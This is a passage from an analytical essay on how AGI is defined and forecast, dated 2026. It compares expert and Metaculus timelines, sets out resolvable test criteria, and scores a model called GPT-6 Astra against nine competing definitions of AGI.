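The first seven describe what a system can do, and only the last describes what happens to society. Technical researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. As Sarma and colleagues point out, someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

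The same forecaster can give very different dates for when AI will be able to do knowledge work and when it will actually do it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He separately forecasts the delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a median of ten years. Together, these forecasts put the second event around 2044, though this is approximate because medians don't strictly add.

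### A new panel of experts

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly questioned the same smaller group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

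The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI by 2050. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on scoring AGI forecasts, gives the report's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

This target is stricter than HLMI about which people machines are compared with, but easier in most other ways, because HLMI includes physical work, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the panel's date is three years later than the 2023 survey's, even though the panel was asked after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The difference in definitions can't easily explain the later date, so who was asked, and how, probably matters a lot.

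One difference is that the institute first asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and then asked what year this would happen if it did. Someone who answers 80%, with a median year of 2050 if it happens, thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their plain median, the kind used in the 2023 survey, would be later than 2050.

The panel didn't give an AGI date in its first round, in summer 2025, so changes in its forecasts have to be judged from another question, about the size of AI's effect on society. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by 2026 they too most often chose "technology of the century". Most individual forecasts changed little.

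Forecasts of a panel's future opinion can be mistaken for the probabilities of the outcomes themselves. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and at first reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. If everyone is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "moderate progress", the chance that it comes first is 100%, not 60%. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

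### Making a definition resolvable

A forecast is resolvable if people can later agree on whether it came true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define the term. Lee notes that Benaich marked two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and that his rule is to count every condition in a prediction, not just the easiest. That rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

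The forecasting website Metaculus defines general AI by listing tests. It has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a stricter one about "general" AI. The first, whose text is in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, was originally about AGI without qualification. The second comes from Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested* has a copy of the second question's criteria from February 2026.

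| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to | Average 90% on a large set of questions from many academic subjects |
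| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt |
| Practical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hardware |
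| Who can do these things | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

In both cases a single unified system has to do every task, so a developer can't combine four specialised programs. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developer settles the question. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of the general question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide.

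Neither question had resolved by mid-2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four "weakly general" tests as passed by February 2026, with only the Atari game left. But he credited the three passes to three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. A newer model could probably pass those three, but someone still has to run the tests, and AI companies have little incentive to work on an old Atari game.

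### Letter and spirit

A system could meet the criteria without being what most people mean by AGI. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, gives the hypothetical example of a developer training GPT-5 specifically on SAT mathematics, the sentence puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would do everything, so it would count as a single system and meet the criteria, but the extra training might make it worse at unrelated tasks and therefore less general.

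Conversely, whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI met the weaker question "in spirit" as early as 2020, and that the Atari requirement has kept it open. The 2020 date is generous to GPT-3, but a model that can prove theorems and write software is still general even if it hasn't explored every room of a video game.

The stricter question could resolve too late or too early. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so the model car task could delay resolution long after AI can do most remote jobs. But the question requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do those jobs. Traders in a very small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. The market's creator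 will settle it by judging whether the system that passes feels like AGI.

Asking a panel whether AGI exists, as LEAP does, is closer to the intended meaning of the term than using a list of tests, though the panel's standard may rise as people get used to better systems. A list of tests doesn't have this problem, but its author has to guess years in advance which tests will still be good evidence of AGI.

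The Metaculus dates also imply that superintelligence will arrive before general AI. In mid-2026 its users expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that, in January 2030, which is ten months before their date for general AI. The questions had different numbers of forecasters, so this isn't a strict contradiction. It does suggest that people who expect superintelligence may not expect it to be able to assemble a model car, which the general AI question requires.

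### The dates side by side

The table lists forecasts in the order people made them. Where a survey asked for a number of years, the date is the year of the survey plus the answer.

| Target | Forecasters | Median date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical person | 170 people working in AI | 2040 | 2012–13 |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2061 | 2016 |
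| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2138 | 2016 |
| 90% of paid tasks | AI conference attendees | 2043 | 2018 |
| 99% of paid tasks | The same attendees | 2068 | 2018 |
| General AI | Metaculus users | About 2070 | 2020 |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2047 | Autumn 2023 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2116 | Autumn 2023 |
| General AI | Metaculus users | June 2033 | October 2025 |
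| Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | April 2026 |
| AGI: better than the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks | LEAP experts | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | September 2027 | Mid-2026 |
| General AI | Metaculus users | November 2030 | Mid-2026 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander | 2034 | 2026 |
| "AGI", undefined | *State of AI Report* | 2027 (a prediction, not a median) | October 2026 |

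Only rows with the same target and kind of forecaster can be compared to see how opinion has changed. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, the date for general AI moved about 40 years closer between 2020 and mid-2026, with more than two of those years coming since October 2025. An earlier 2026 list from Metaculus gave June 2028 for weakly general AI, and that date has since moved forward by about nine months.

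The forecasts from 2026 alone span 23 years. Among forecasts that define their target, the earliest dates are for passing four tests and for replacing programmers, and the latest is for beating leading experts at most mental work. You would expect roughly this order from the difficulty of the targets. But Alexander's date is 16 years earlier than LEAP's, even though their targets are fairly similar.

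### Would better definitions help?

There is good evidence that forecasters would disagree even if they all used the same definition, because they disagree about the facts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%, though there is little room for confusion about what counts as solving one of these problems. In another project, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion.

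Even a single team with a fixed definition can be very unsure how to predict a date from the evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. Their model originally set this requirement as a level of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. They now call this method's weaknesses "huge", because nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any is. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the company's programmers.

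Definitions won't make forecasters agree, but they are still useful because they show whether a disagreement is about AI or about the meaning of "AGI". Suppose one person forecasts AGI in 2030 and another in 2060. If the second person means full automation of labour, and would forecast 2032 for what the first person calls AGI, they hardly disagree about AI. If both mean the same thing, they do disagree about AI, and they can look for evidence that would settle the question.

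Precise targets also let people check forecasts against what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress, which would have been impossible if the forecasts had only been about "AGI". Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Forecasters who underestimated progress over such a short period could still be right about a date in the 2040s.

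The size of each effect is hard to measure because no survey has varied everything at once. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by 69 years, far more than the difference between any two groups of forecasters in the 2023 survey. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Changing the answer format moved the date by 17 years, about the same as the gap between Alexander and LEAP. These figures come from questions about events that seemed decades away, and wording may matter less for events people expect within five years.

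A better survey would ask the same people, in the same month, about several targets. It would ask separately when AI could do a kind of work and when it would be doing that work, and it would give everyone the same warm-up questions. The results would be useful to governments, whose plans also depend on definitions. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

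## What the definitions say about GPT-6 Astra

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI in 2027 at the earliest, but that September two of the most powerful people in the AI industry said it had already arrived. Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Astra is useful for comparing definitions because people largely agree about its test results but still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

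### The claims

In March, before Astra came out, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, first said that AGI existed. On a podcast, the interviewer Lex Fridman suggested that an AI would qualify if it could run a successful technology company worth over a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to Geo News (2026). R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes his modest example, an agent that creates a viral app, which is briefly worth a billion dollars and then dies away. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By his own account, AI could not yet do his job, even though Fridman had asked about a chief executive's job.

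Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. He said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

At Astra's launch, Brockman went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI was not a sharp, measurable threshold, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he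 said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This claim is very hard to prove wrong because it covers three models, one of which doesn't exist yet.

Huang followed on 6 September, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he mentioned Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, because he sells the chips, and so does Brockman, whose company sells the model. Those incentives are a good reason to want a test, though they don't make either man wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant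 marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### The evidence in September

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither September statement had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which has its own conference and journal, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's game in 1950. It listed these results from OpenAI, among others:

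| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
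| AutomationBench | Automate work that has several steps | 41.4% |

Astra was also faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, down from 75, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The benchmark percentages don't show how Astra compares with people. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench could be better or much worse than most office workers would manage. The exception is ARC-AGI-3, which has a human baseline. ARC Prize gave Astra 99.9% or 62.7% on it, depending on the harness.

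The society had no results from Astra for some of the older tests. It could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. The society's list also includes tests that a language model can't take alone because they need a robot, such as the coffee test.

The society was careful about results from other systems. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised it, which means putting it into a form that a computer can check. This is good evidence that Astra can formalise difficult mathematics, but not that it could have found the proof.

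Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence did not yet support the claim that Astra was AGI. The society distinguished abilities that nobody had tested from abilities that Astra had been shown to lack, so Astra might still qualify.

The market research firm Forrester appears to reach the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts judged Astra on learning, collaboration and building tools. They conceded that its learning lasts only for a session, that it collaborates unreliably, and that it needs close supervision. Their "competent" AGI therefore differs from Google DeepMind's Level 2, which requires a comparison with skilled adults. Forrester and the AGI Society could agree on every fact about Astra and still reach different verdicts because they define AGI differently.

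### Ten tasks, of which AI must pass eight

When Marcus rejected Huang's claim, he offered a test from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two chose ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

| Who can do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
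| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately; answer similar questions about a new novel; write engaging obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
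| The most accomplished people | Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays good enough for an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, and can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, as long as it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. After a mathematician raised concerns about the last task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must get right.

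This is a much higher bar than human-level ability. A system that passes all six easier tasks still needs two of the four hardest, and hardly anyone could do two of those. If the judges decide that AI can't write prize-winning books or screenplays, it has to pass everything else, including the Nobel-level discoveries. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped write a different definition, the one based on an educated adult. The objection is fair, because a system could fail the test and still be as general as a person, although passing would be very strong evidence of generality.

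The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a launch-day post in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten. A few days later, according to Business Today, he thought Astra met one or two. The most likely candidates are the video games and the proofs. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and simple compared with "almost any new video game", and the Navier–Stokes proof is only one success, while the bet requires twenty out of twenty. On legal work, OpenAI quoted an executive at the legal AI company Harvey, a customer, who compared Astra's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer", but this praise doesn't show that Astra never invents a case.

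In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called Astra impressive and was pleased that it built explicit models of how each game worked, as he had long argued AI should. He saw the key unknown as how robust that ability was outside the test.

### The verdicts

The next table applies nine criteria to Astra. The verdicts are inferences from the published results, except for Marcus's estimate in the last row. The people who wrote the definitions have not endorsed these inferences.

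| Definition | Evidence required | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang in March: create a business worth $1 billion, however briefly | Repeated attempts without human help | No such trial in the AGI Society's comparison | Undetermined |
| Brockman in spring: do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer | A broad sample of such tasks | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not met, if those tests are typical |
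| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: handle a very wide range of tasks, including new ones described in a prompt | Use in many different fields | Results in mathematics, software, science and office work | Met |
| Competent AGI: match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | The same tasks given to professionals in many fields | High scores, but few comparisons with professionals | Undetermined |
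| Educated adult: score 100% across ten mental abilities | Grades for all ten, including memory between sessions | No official score | Undetermined, probably not met |
| Google DeepMind's profile: match typical adults on all ten faculties | Private, audited tests with a representative human sample | No complete profile | Undetermined |
| ARC Prize: learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Tests of skills that take months to learn, as well as short games | 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Undetermined |
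| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Comparisons with workers across most of the economy | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; mixed results on Epoch AI's staff tasks | Not met if physical work counts; otherwise undetermined |
| Marcus and Brundage: pass eight of ten tasks | A ruling by the judges | Marcus's estimate of one or two | Not met, on that estimate |

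GPT-6 Astra clearly meets only one of the definitions, and language models already met that one in 2023. Meeting it is therefore no reason to think that September 2026 was special.

Brockman's spring standard is the most awkward one for OpenAI because he chose it himself. Astra fails 27% of OSWorld, though its failure rate on everyday computer tasks may be lower, since benchmark designers tend to pick hard tasks. But it also fails more than half of AutomationBench, which a system that can do "almost any" computer task shouldn't. Either the test is unusually hard or Brockman was using an easier standard by September.

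The row on the educated adult includes the word "probably" because notes don't count as real memory under that definition. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman called such questions "details". He cared whether a system could learn from its user and adapt, regardless of whether it did so by changing its internal numbers or by writing on a scratchpad, and he was struck by how far the scratchpad approach had come. The earlier argument for testing behaviour supports him, but he would still need to show that Astra, with its notes, learns over weeks as well as an adult does. Forrester's analysts saw it learn only within a session.

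ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win the games with the Standard harness. If Astra had to do this, its verdict would change from "undetermined" to "not met". But that harness partly tests note-taking, and the lack of evidence about languages, trades and professions matters more.

A score on OpenAI's own GDPval benchmark would have been the most relevant evidence of whether Astra meets the charter's definition, but Blick notes that the launch included no figure that would settle the question. Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra fell in the ranking on GDPval-AA v2, a separate test of work in 44 occupations. That result doesn't settle the question either, because a ranking of models can't show whether any of them outperforms a professional.

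OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans", isn't in the table because it's unclear what evidence it requires. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it meant, at what, and with what tools. In the same article, Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A few such failures wouldn't stop Astra from being a Competent AGI, which only has to succeed at "most" tasks, but they could easily keep it from getting the perfect score that the educated-adult definition requires.

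### Models released since September

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra and several strong competitors came out by the end of November, but none of them changes a verdict in the table.

Claude Fable 5.2 has come closest to one of the harder tasks in the bet, which is to write 10,000 lines of code without bugs. *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)* reports that one engineer used it to direct over 1,000 AI agents for eight days, and they built a prototype operating system from scratch. The operating system must be far longer than 10,000 lines, but as a prototype it may have bugs. The model also designed three working electronic devices from a one-paragraph prompt.

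The newer models score higher on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark doesn't test long-term learning, and in November Epoch AI found none that met its standard for an employee. The undetermined rows would stay undetermined even if every score in the AGI Society's comparison rose to 100%, because settling them requires comparisons with people and tests that last for weeks.

### Comparison with an earlier set of verdicts

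J. E. Aguilera Briones had carried out a similar exercise in June 2026, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six positions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under the Levels of AGI, the psychometric definition or the definition based on learning new skills. The result under the economic definition was indeterminate without evidence that AI could replace workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts.

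He also explains why the claim sounds stronger than it is. Its comparison group, the well-educated adult, comes from a demanding definition that covers the whole range of mental abilities, but the claim requires success only on "many" tasks, which is far easier.

Later results don't justify changing any of his three refusals to a certification, but they do remove the grounds for two of them. His evidence on learning included the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles. Leading models now solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and have beaten the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, so the low scores no longer support a "no". For the Levels of AGI, he relied on a 2023 rating of language models as Emerging, which is far too old to apply to Astra. In both cases, "undetermined" is now the better verdict.

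His psychometric verdict rests on GPT-5's scores, so it says little about Astra. His economic verdict is unchanged.

Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and he accepts that others need to repeat the exercise. His audit of who is behind a definition may be the most useful part. It covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check, and who may change the standard. Huang's announcement does badly on every count, since he gave no definition to check and his company profits from the verdict. ARC Prize does much better. It wrote its definition before testing Astra, published the results under both harnesses, and declined to call the model AGI although that would have brought enormous publicity.

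### Should anyone seek a verdict?

One response to so many undetermined rows is to stop asking whether a system has human-level intelligence. Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" isn't a property a system could have, because people differ from one another and human ability is fitted to a particular range of tasks. On this view, calling a machine "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

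AI makes this problem worse. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that AI's abilities don't go together the way people's do. A model can solve research-level mathematics and fail at a routine office task, so no single number can rank it above or below people. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to the *Nature* commentary that called current systems generally intelligent, also warns against mistaking benchmark scores for real-world flexibility.

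The argument may also continue however good AI gets. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. People never settle how to use the words for these concepts, because the words express approval as well as describe things. "Intelligence" is partly such a word, so people may agree about what Astra can do and still never agree about whether it is intelligent.

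Johnson argues that Astra is not AGI because the term has no stable definition. But without a standard to judge Astra by, she can't conclude that it falls short either.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a good reply to people who would drop the idea entirely. He argues that a vague destination looks vaguer as you get close to it, but that doesn't mean it was never there. From 500 miles away, a city is a dot on the map. As you drive in, you pass warehouses and then suburbs, and you can't say exactly where the city began, but an hour later you are in the middle of it. Brockman's experience fits this. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

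Irving's reply works against the argument that AGI must be meaningless because people can't agree whether it has arrived. It is less effective against Majumdar's complaint that the word has several meanings. "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes someone tall, but everyone who uses the word is at least talking about height. "AGI" is both vague and ambiguous. ARC Prize defines it by learning and OpenAI's charter defines it by work, so a system could be well past one boundary and far short of the other. Getting closer to AGI won't resolve this ambiguity, so somebody has to choose a definition.

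But the ambiguity doesn't always matter. No AI system from 2015 met any of the nine definitions in the table, and almost anyone would call a system that met all nine an AGI. The term is clear enough in both cases, and people planning for a system that meets all nine don't have to settle the definition first. For a system in between, like Astra, it is better to name the specific ability. Huang could have written that Astra learns small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who finish them, a remarkable result that ARC Prize had already measured.
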